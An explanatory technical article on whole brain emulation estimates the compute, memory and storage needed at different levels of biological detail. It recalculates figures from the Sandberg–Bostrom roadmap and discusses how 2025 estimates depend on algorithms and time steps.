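# Compute and storage requirements of whole brain emulation at different levels of detail

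## What running an emulated brain involves, and the units used to measure it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain into software. A laboratory would preserve the brain, scan it in very fine detail, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. The model should then behave essentially as the original brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for the idea after a workshop at Oxford, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field's progress since then.

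A computer runs an emulated brain mostly by repeating one step. It stores a very long list of numbers that describe the brain at one instant, then calculates the list for the next instant using fixed rules for how each number changes under the influence of its neighbours. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, this requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules they follow, but not an understanding of why a given piece of cortex is wired as it is. The program also needs a simulated body, and perhaps simulated surroundings, to supply the model's sensations and carry out its movements, and these take up part of the computing.

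### Emulation and simulation

The two words overlap in ordinary use, and Sandberg and Bostrom separate them with a little formalism. Let a system have a state x(t), inputs I and outputs O, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and a matching initial state. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore reproduces the original's internal state changes as well as its outputs.

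Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistics of the text and can imitate the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and more computing power cannot supply the missing information.

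An emulation cannot be expected to match the original brain's activity exactly. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that two copies that start in very slightly different states soon behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way that the original brain might have.

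Neuroscientists also use "simulation" for any neural model that runs on a computer. Researchers building human-scale simulations have had to generate the wiring from statistics, because no synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain exists. These simulations show how large a model a computer can run, but they do not reproduce any particular person's brain.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling, with a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that sends them. Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms (ions) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger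 the release of a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The usual size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience.

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Much of the computation needed to run a brain model depends on how many of these events occur each second and how much arithmetic each one takes.

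The simplest spiking models give a whole neuron a single voltage. In a real neuron, the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from the voltage at the cell body, so more detailed models divide the cell into compartments, short pieces that each have one voltage, and calculate the current between neighbours. The numbers that change as a model runs are called state variables. A "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron has one state variable; it adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and resets after each spike. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the ion channels, has at least four per compartment, so a neuron with five compartments has at least twenty, not counting its synapses.

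Non-neuronal cells called glia may also carry signals. Some neurons have direct electrical connections, and chemicals called neuromodulators affect whole groups of cells at once. Most large models leave these out.

### How many, how often, and how well anyone knows

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. Goriely (2024) re-examined the study's statistics in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. The mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, so the 95 per cent interval for the average is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same counting technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a convincing explanation for the gap. The difference hardly matters for sizing a computer, since the lowest and highest bounds differ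 by a factor of 1.6.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives about 150 trillion for the cerebral cortex, or some 7,000 per neuron, based on counts from sampled slices. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion, plus or minus 17 per cent, for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. But the cortex has only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons, compared with 69 billion in the cerebellum, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* found no convincing estimates of synaptic density outside the cortex. The usual whole-brain range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses is in effect the neuron count multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Its lower end looks slightly too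 low, since the cortex alone seems to have more.

Average firing rates are the least certain of the three. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, many of them from patients, frequently average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* uses the brain's energy supply to estimate a lower average for cortical neurons, about 0.16 spikes a second. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the recordings, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells. Perhaps 90 per cent of neurons are nearly silent and go undetected, which would inflate recorded averages about tenfold. The energy-based estimate also has weaknesses, since it relies on an assumed figure for the energy used per spike and covers only the cortex.

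In his 2020 report on brain computation for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, though the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. One to a few spikes a second is a reasonable round figure, but it is not a measurement of the whole brain.

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. An average of ten spikes a second would raise the upper end to 10^16, making the estimate uncertain by a factor of 1,000 before any choice about how to model a synapse.

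### The assumption that small details can be summarised

No foreseeable computer could simulate every molecule in a brain. Emulation is therefore practical only if a simplified description can replace the details below some size without changing how the brain behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and list it among the assumptions that whole brain emulation depends on.

Some systems can be modeled accurately without tracking their small-scale details. A model of a laser can follow a few large-scale patterns of light and ignore the individual atoms. A program that emulates an old computer can work with ones and zeros, because the exact currents in the circuits don't affect the logic. Turbulent fluid can't be simplified this way, because small eddies keep feeding into large ones, and the large-scale flow can't be predicted without modeling them.

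A brain emulation might model nothing smaller than the synapse, using a simple rule for the synapse's signal and strength in place of the chemistry inside. It might instead need more detail and have to track the concentrations of many chemicals, but not single molecules. Experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating one neuron, which is some reason for caution about using less detailed models. This finding shows that single cells can matter but leaves open whether the details inside them do.

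The hardware estimate depends more on the level below which biological detail can be left out than on any count of cells. Participants in the 2007 workshop mostly placed this level somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of small molecules, and across that range the roadmap's estimate rises from 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

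No one has settled the question of scale separation, even in a small animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. When Coefficient Giving published its report in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues found that by 2025 models could reproduce particular behaviours. The slow progress is weak evidence for or against scale separation, because a wiring diagram does not include the strengths of the connections, and a model at the right level of detail would still fail if those strengths were wrong.

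### Five quantities that people run together

Discussions of "the computing power of the brain" often mix up five different demands on a machine. A deliberately crude model helps separate them. Suppose the model has 10^14 synapses, each represented by one four-byte number, and the program updates all of them every 0.1 milliseconds, a common time step.

Operations per second measure how much arithmetic the emulation requires. If each update takes one operation, updating the crude model's 10^14 synapses 10^4 times a second requires 10^14 × 10^4 = 10^18 operations per second. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it would greatly reduce this number.

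Memory capacity is the space needed to hold all the state variables at once, in memory fast enough for the processors to work from. Here it is 4 × 10^14 bytes, or 400 terabytes. One of the larger graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) holds 288 gigabytes, so the state variables alone would fill about 1,400 GPUs.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which bytes move between that memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Reading each number once per step requires moving 4 × 10^18 bytes a second, and writing the results back doubles that. A machine with ample memory and arithmetic capacity can still spend most of its time waiting for data.

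Processors have to communicate because each neuron's thousands of synapses will be spread across many chips. If neurons average one spike a second, about 86 billion spikes a second have to reach all of their destinations. The delay of each message matters as well as the volume, because a chip cannot start the next time step until the spikes it needs have arrived.

Long-term storage holds data that doesn't need to be read at full speed, mainly the scan images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these images would take up 2 to 2.8 × 10^21 bytes for a human brain scanned at a resolution of 10 nanometres, several million times the memory of the crude model. A figure for "storing a brain" is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows whether it refers to the scan or the model.

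The distinctions matter in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on models of mammalian brains, and that raw arithmetic is a lesser limit.

### Reading a figure in FLOP/s

The usual unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed.

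Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and using fewer bits reduces precision but makes calculations faster. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits, many other applications use 32 as standard, and AI chips do much of their work in 16 or 8. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit state variables. Coefficient Giving guesses that 8 bits would be enough to represent a spike's effect at a synapse, citing estimates that a neuron's voltage has 6 to 7 bits of usable resolution.

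A machine's peak speed is how fast it could run if every circuit were busy all the time, and its sustained speed is how fast it runs a given program. A program that keeps a tenth of the arithmetic units busy needs a machine with ten times the peak speed calculated from its equations alone.

The American supercomputer El Capitan has a measured speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips that xAI assembled in 2024, has a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Because the two figures differ in precision and in whether they were measured, their ratio is a poor guide to which machine would run a given brain model faster.

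The real-time factor is computing time divided by simulated time. Lu and colleagues reported factors of 65 to 118.8 for a simulation with 86 billion model neurons, so each second of brain activity took between one and two minutes to compute. A slower simulation can run on a slower machine, but it still needs the same total number of operations per simulated hour and enough memory to hold the whole model.

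The quantities are large enough to need unfamiliar prefixes. The examples in the last column come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Prefix | Factor | In bytes, about as much as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tera | 10^12 | one laptop with a one-terabyte drive | 41 teraFLOP/s: Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 |
| Peta | 10^15 | such a laptop for every pupil in a school of 1,000 | 5.4 petabytes: El Capitan's fast memory |
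| Exa | 10^18 | one for everybody in a city of a million | 1.74 exaFLOP/s: El Capitan's speed |
| Zetta | 10^21 | one for every eighth person on Earth | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes: images of a human brain at 10 nanometres |

### The cost of fitting the model

All of these quantities describe a model whose parameters are already correct, and finding those parameters is a separate task. A scan may show that a synapse exists and how large it is, but its strength and the properties of the cell's ion channels must be inferred. Researchers infer them by running a model, comparing its activity with recordings, adjusting the parameters and repeating the process, often many times. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation this required by first tuning a network of 0.2 billion neurons and using the result to set up the full network.

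The compute needed to adjust an emulation's parameters depends on the number of parameters, the amount and type of data, and the method used. Zanichelli and colleagues found no benchmarks to support a reliable general estimate, and their own figures cover only running the emulation.

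## Published estimates of compute and memory at each level of detail

Discussions of how much hardware a human brain emulation needs often start from two tables in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, one for memory and one for processing. Both tables use the same multiplication as the crude synapse model above, with different inputs at each level of detail. The inputs are all assumptions rather than measurements, each made to roughly the nearest power of ten, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the estimates "quite debatable".

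### The eleven levels

John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, proposed the list of levels, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. Level 1 treats the mind as a set of information-processing modules, and level 2 models about 100,000 connected brain regions. Level 3 models the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 is the first to include individual neurons and their spikes, and level 5 adds compartments, ion channels and currents.

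The remaining levels describe the cell's chemistry. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. Level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, and level 9 adds their positions inside the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 tracks their quantum interactions. The roadmap has no processing estimate for levels 1, 2 or 11.

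The table below combines the two original tables for levels 3 to 10. The last column shows the product of the roadmap's inputs, which differs from the printed total at levels 4 and 5.

| Level | Entities | Bytes per entity | Memory | FLOP per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s, printed | FLOP/s, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 5 | 50 terabytes | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
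| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 synapses | 8 | 8 petabytes | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables each | 1 per variable | 10 petabytes | 10^3 per millisecond per compartment | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 1 | 1 exabyte | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 1 | 10 exabytes | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
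| 8. Protein complexes | 10^20 states | 1 | 100 exabytes | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 9. Location of complexes | 10^21 states | 1 | 1 zettabyte | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 bytes | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

The roadmap's processing table doesn't specify a number format, so the operations could be 16-bit, 32-bit or 64-bit. Most figures in the memory column are based on one byte per state variable, which allows only 256 different values. With the 32-bit variables that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, level 5 would need 40 petabytes instead of 10.

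A more detailed emulation needs more computing power but, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, less understanding. The mechanics of molecules are well known, whereas a modeller who replaces a cell with a simple unit has to know what the unit should do. As detail decreases, the data required also change from huge quantities of simple facts, such as where each molecule is, to smaller quantities of complicated ones.

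### Working out levels 4 and 5

The roadmap's level 4 model has 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, or 10^15 synapses in total. Each synapse takes eight bytes, four to record which neuron it connects to and four for state variables, so the synapses take 8 petabytes. The neurons would add only 10 terabytes, even at 100 bytes each. Four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so a plain address would need a fifth byte, which would bring the total to 9 petabytes.

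For processing, each synapse takes ten operations per step and the program takes 1,000 steps a second:

10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s.

The printed total of 10^18 does not follow from the inputs beside it. It would be right if an update took one operation, or if the brain had 10^14 synapses. With the lower count of 150 trillion synapses in the cerebral cortex, the same formula gives 1.5 × 10^18, which is close to the printed total.

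The level 5 estimate also starts from 10^15, here the number of compartments, roughly one per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom explain why so many might be necessary. Modellers commonly make a compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades along a dendrite. That would allow compartments 100 to 200 micrometres long, but in heavily branched neurons the short gaps between branches force the length down to 10 micrometres or less. Storing ten one-byte variables per compartment takes 10 petabytes, not counting the fixed parameters and the list of which compartments touch. Ten bytes of parameters and a seven-byte address per compartment would raise the total to about 27 petabytes.

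The operation count for a compartment comes from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), which counts the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of each of eleven neuron models. The Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 120 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, or 1,200 per millisecond, if calculating an exponential counts as ten operations.

The roadmap rounds this to 10^3 operations "per ms per compartment" and then multiplies by 10^4 steps a second. But a second contains only 10^3 milliseconds, and the per-millisecond figure already includes all ten steps. The calculation should be

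10^15 × 1,200 × 10^3 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s,

about an eighth of the printed 10^22. The true cost might be two or three times higher, because the basic Hodgkin–Huxley model has four state variables and the roadmap assumes ten.

The two corrections go in opposite directions. With both applied, detailed electrophysiology requires about 100 times as much compute as spiking neurons, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the printed figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes the original 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 without correction.

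Sandberg and Bostrom could reasonably tolerate errors of this size because they were forecasting dates, and they estimated that a factor of ten moves a date by only about five years. A factor of ten matters much more to someone deciding how large a machine to build.

### A memory figure too large by a factor of 100 billion

The roadmap's appendix collects about twenty other estimates, including well-known ones by Moravec, Merkle and Kurzweil. The last row has no named source and essentially repeats the level 5 model. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments each, four variables and ten parameters per compartment, and one byte for each of these fourteen numbers. The printed results are 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 1.12 × 10^28 bits.

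Both are wrong. The processing figure is 10^15 compartments times 1,200 operations, which covers only one millisecond of brain time. A full second takes 1,000 times as many operations, or 1.2 × 10^21, which matches the recalculated level 5 figure. The roadmap contains two totals for nearly the same model, 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^18, and the correct total lies between them.

The memory should be

10^15 compartments × 14 bytes × 8 bits = 1.12 × 10^17 bits,

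or 14 petabytes. The printed number is larger by exactly 10^11. That is the number of neurons in the model, so the likeliest explanation is that the calculation included it twice. A quick comparison shows that something went wrong: 1.12 × 10^28 bits is over four times the memory that the roadmap allots at level 10 for the type, position and velocity of every molecule in the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the mistake in 2025, when they gave the roadmap's storage range as 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The lower figure also looks doubtful. It matches an estimate by Eugen Leitl, which the roadmap summarises as 10^13 synapses, each with a 34-bit address and 8-bit values for state, weight and delay. At 58 bits per synapse, the total is 5.8 × 10^14 bits, roughly a tenth of the printed figure, although Leitl's own calculation may have included something that the summary omits.

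The roadmap's main memory table gives a better range. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a processing range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s beside the storage range, and this processing range covers levels 3 to 9. The memory for those levels runs from 50 terabytes to 1 zettabyte, or 4 × 10^14 to 8 × 10^21 bits, so the uncertainty in memory is a factor of 20 million instead of 2 trillion.

### Two models costed in 2025

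Zanichelli and colleagues based their own estimates on two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and each arriving spike produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve called an alpha function. The more complex one divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. This reproduces short-term plasticity, the changes in a synapse's effect that last from milliseconds to seconds.

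The team counted operations using the approach in Skocik and Long's *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, and extrapolated to whole brains from estimated numbers of neurons and synapses. Their 16-bit estimates assume a program that updates everything at each time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short online summary of the work, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model needs about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10^19 FLOP/s.

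Those numbers probably come from multiplying the number of synapses by the memory and compute each one needs. With 150 trillion synapses and four bytes per variable, 1 to 3 petabytes can hold two to five variables per synapse, about what the two synapse models need. At 10,000 steps per second, 10^19 FLOP/s allows about seven operations per synapse per step. The agreement with the recalculated level 4 is partly coincidence, because the roadmap assumes several times more synapses but a tenth as many steps per second.

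The neurons take up surprisingly little of this. Running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in one compartment for each of 86 billion neurons costs

8.6 × 10^10 × 1,200 × 10^3 ≈ 10^17 FLOP/s.

Five compartments per neuron require 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a twentieth of the total. So the more complex model, which belongs to level 5, needs only about a hundredth of the computing that the roadmap's inputs imply for that level. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of compartments. A hundred per neuron would take 10^19 FLOP/s, as much as all the synapses, and 10,000 would take 10^21, which is the roadmap's figure.

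It is still unclear how many compartments a faithful model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues say that very detailed models could require hundreds. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which software turns a microscope reconstruction of a neuron into thousands of compartments and modellers then merge them, checking that the model still responds correctly to test inputs. The error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls. There is no established rule for when to stop merging, and the right point depends on how demanding the test inputs are.

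Both 2025 models omit long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia. Without long-term plasticity, an emulation built on them could not form new lasting memories. Simple long-term learning need not take much more memory, since one more 32-bit variable at each of 150 trillion synapses adds 0.6 petabytes. The requirements for neuromodulators and glia are much harder to estimate, because their functional importance is still poorly understood and a modeller would not know how much of them to include. Zanichelli and colleagues state that neither model is an upper bound.

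In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons, from the same team, writes that a digital neuron with its synapses usually needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and 1 to 10 million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, this comes to 0.09 to 9 petabytes and roughly 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The memory range includes the summary's 1 to 3 petabytes, but the processing estimate is ten to a hundred times lower than the summary's. A gap of that size could come from updating synapses only when spikes arrive, or from his figure being a rule of thumb for many species, some of which have far fewer synapses per neuron than humans.

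### What the workshop participants thought

Sandberg and Bostrom report that the workshop's preference for levels 4 to 6 came from an informal poll. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

Fiala, who proposed the levels, argued that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain. Other participants set that minimum at level 5. Fiala thought an emulation would probably need level 6 or a more detailed level to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation.

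The two who wanted levels 8 and 9 expected that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood the basics. The first emulation might therefore need much more compute than later ones, because nobody would yet know which details were safe to drop.

The poll records informed opinion from a small meeting. The roadmap names thirteen participants, several of them philosophers, all interested enough in emulation to attend. The poll mainly influenced the roadmap itself, which concentrates on levels 4 to 6 as a result.

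### Whether spiking neurons are enough

The disagreement is partly about what counts as "enough". Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation as one that includes nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of their synapses, distinguishes cell types, uses at least point neurons and runs at the timescale of spikes. A level 4 model can meet that definition, though they add that meeting it does not make a model accurate. Schons requires more of a biologically faithful emulation, including detailed multi-compartment neurons, the growth and pruning of connections, non-neuronal cells and interacting neuromodulators. These requirements go well beyond level 4.

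The best evidence for level 4 comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring diagram to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons with simple integrate-and-fire units, and Schons reports that they validated it against known feeding and grooming circuits. For those behaviours, the wiring apparently carries much of the information. In the workshop talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) suggested that the computing may be less daunting than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is sufficient. But feeding and grooming are a small part of what a fly does, and the fly result provides little evidence on whether such a model could keep a person's memories and skills.

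Level 3 may be too coarse, because it replaces spikes with average rates, and the brain recognises some images faster than it could average the spikes. Some synapses also strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision better than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the evidence that timing is essential incomplete, but think it prudent to assume that an emulation needs a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Their own level 4 row uses steps of 1 millisecond, which may not be fine enough. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would raise the row's recalculated total to 10^20.

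Izhikevich showed that a model representing a whole neuron as one unit, with two variables and four adjustable parameters, can reproduce all twenty of the firing patterns he considered typical of real neurons, using 13 operations per millisecond. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron uses only about 5, but it reproduces so few of the patterns that he advised against using it except for mathematical analysis. His comparison is limited as a guide to brain emulation because the patterns are responses to simple pulses of current, whereas a neuron in the brain receives thousands of inputs scattered over its dendrites.

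Those inputs can interact before they reach the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which branches of a dendrite behave like small neural networks, and they think a single-unit model may be unable to reproduce this. But they also cite a 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, according to which models with only a few compartments can perform most computations of known biological relevance, except possibly some kinds of dendritic processing. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations.

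If that is right, level 4 is strictly speaking insufficient, but using five compartments would fix this and add only about 5 percent to the 2025 estimate. The estimate would rise much more only if dendrites need hundreds or thousands of compartments, and the evidence for dendritic computation does not by itself show that they do.

Researchers have identified about 200 kinds of molecule involved in changing a synapse's strength. Much of this chemistry may be redundant, with several pathways carrying out the same few functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that a single weight is too simple to represent a synapse and that a handful of state variables would cover most of what experimenters observe. Zanichelli and colleagues say the Tsodyks–Markram model fits measurements of short-term plasticity well.

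It is less clear how to model long-term plasticity. The simplest rules based on spike timing fail to reproduce effects that depend on bursts or spike frequency, so modellers have had to add interactions among several spikes or simulate calcium flow. The tip of a synapse is also so small that it may contain only a few molecules of a given kind, and the resulting randomness makes chemical switches unreliable even if they would be stable in a larger volume. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a model might need only the statistics of this behaviour, not the molecules themselves, but they leave open whether the full chain of reactions is necessary.

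Some of the slower chemistry clearly can't be left out of an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would resemble a severely confused person unable to form new memories. Lasting changes in neurons also involve switching genes on and off, and neuromodulators can move a whole network from one pattern of activity to another. Linssen and Koene discuss a more specific example from genetics, a common variant of the COMT gene that affects working memory by altering how quickly an enzyme breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain.

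This example shows that molecules affect thinking, but not that an emulation must simulate them. A level 4 model could include a number for how fast dopamine disappears and set it differently for different people. Gene activity changes over minutes to hours, so a program could also update it far less often than the neurons. The harder problem is that hundreds of genetic variants have small effects on intelligence test scores, and Linssen and Koene warn that small effects can combine into large ones. Researchers would have to discover which variants matter and how to read the corresponding numbers from a scan.

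Adding a few compartments and synaptic variables to level 4 keeps the total near 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, and adding thousands of compartments raises it to about 10^21. Tracking a hundred metabolites in every small piece of every neuron raises it to 10^25. Most of the arguments against level 4 support adding compartments and synaptic variables. Only Fiala's argument, for level 6, implies that an emulation would need far more computing power than any existing computer has, and it holds only if the chemistry can't be summarized the way short-term plasticity has been.

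Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation can also model different parts of a system at different levels of detail, so a computationally demanding model could be confined to the cells that need it. To find out how much detail is needed, they propose building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, simplifying it step by step, and noting when its behaviour changes. Linssen and Koene think the result would be a curve of accuracy against cost, with no natural cut-off. They expect people to choose different points on it, and some to pay for improvements that others could not detect.

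## How algorithms, time steps and numerical precision change the operation count

The operation count of an emulation depends on its algorithm, time step and number format as well as its level of detail. The 2025 estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s for a human-scale model assumes a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. Almost all of those updates happen at synapses where no spike has arrived, and a better program can skip them. Such a program can solve the equations of the simpler 2025 model with about 10^16 operations per second of brain time.

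### Counting neuron updates and synaptic events

In 2007, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, compared two families of algorithm. A clock-driven program updates every neuron at each tick of a clock. An event-driven program updates a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike. One second of brain time costs a clock-driven program

c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p.

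N is the number of neurons, dt is the time step in seconds, F is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and p is the average number of synapses per neuron. Updating one neuron once takes c_U operations, and delivering one spike to one synapse takes c_P operations, usually a single addition. Each simulated second therefore requires N/dt neuron updates and F × N × p synaptic events.

The event-driven formula in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* is

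(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p,

where c_S is the cost of calculating when a neuron will next spike, and c_Q is the average cost of adding events to a time-ordered queue and removing them. Each arriving spike can incur all three costs, because it changes the receiving neuron's voltage and may advance, delay or cancel a spike that the program had already scheduled.

Simulating a brain of N = 10^11 neurons, with an average firing rate of F = 1 Hz and p = 10^4 synapses per neuron, with a time step of dt = 0.1 milliseconds requires N/dt = 10^15 neuron updates per second and F × N × p = 10^15 synaptic updates per second. The two counts are equal for any N at these values of F, p and dt, because their ratio is F × p × dt = 1.

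The table shows how the clock-driven total changes with the time step and the firing rate. Each synaptic event counts as one operation, each update of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with one synaptic current as six, and each update of a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron as 120. These counts are the same in any number format.

| Time step | Spikes per second | Neuron updates | Synaptic events | Total, integrate-and-fire | Total, Hodgkin–Huxley |
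|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 7 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 1 ms | 1 | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 | step too coarse |
| 0.01 ms | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 0.1 ms | 0.1 | 10^15 | 10^14 | 6.1 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 0.1 ms | 10 | 10^15 | 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^17 |

Making the time step ten times shorter requires nearly ten times as many operations in either model. A tenfold higher firing rate roughly doubles the operation count for the simple neurons and barely changes it for the Hodgkin–Huxley ones. Brette and colleagues likewise concluded that neuron updates would probably account for most of the computation at cortical firing rates. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* found that run time for a network of 50,000 neurons grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

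Of the two terms, the one with fewer operations can still take longer to run. According to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), clock-driven simulators spend most of their time delivering spikes, because each delivery reads and writes scattered memory locations, which takes longer than the addition itself.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Updating every synapse at every step would take N × p/dt = 10^19 updates a second. The clock-driven formula has no such term because it assumes that each spike raises a conductance in the receiving neuron, and that this conductance then decays exponentially at the same rate for all synapses of one type. The sum of these conductances decays at that rate too, so the program can keep one total per neuron for each type, shrink it by a fixed factor at each step, and add the synapse's weight whenever a spike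 arrives.

This shortcut replaces 10,000 equations with one and gives mathematically identical results. It also works for the alpha-function synapses of the simpler 2025 model, using two variables per neuron. Brette and colleagues warn that it fails for nonlinear synapses, including those that saturate and those that use NMDA receptors, which are important in learning.

A synapse whose response depends on its past activity, such as the Tsodyks–Markram synapse, needs its own variables, but the program doesn't have to update them at every time step. The synapse's resources recover along a known curve, so the program can store the time of the last spike and calculate the recovery when the next one arrives. This reduces the number of updates per second from 1/dt to F, a factor of 1/(F × dt), or 10,000 in the example above.

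*Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde et al., 2025) makes the same calculation for 3 spikes a second and gets about 3,000 time steps between spikes at a synapse. But a neuron with 10,000 synapses then receives a spike every 0.03 milliseconds, which is shorter than a time step. The paper therefore updates synapses only when spikes arrive and neurons at every time step, and scales this hybrid method to 2 million neurons with a learning rule running.

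Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in one passage that event-driven synapses reduce the computing needed for a whole brain by "a couple" of orders of magnitude, and in another by "several". A thousandfold reduction is plausible for their simpler model. Its 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons need about 5 × 10^15 operations a second and the synaptic events perhaps 10^15 more, compared with 10^19 for updating everything.

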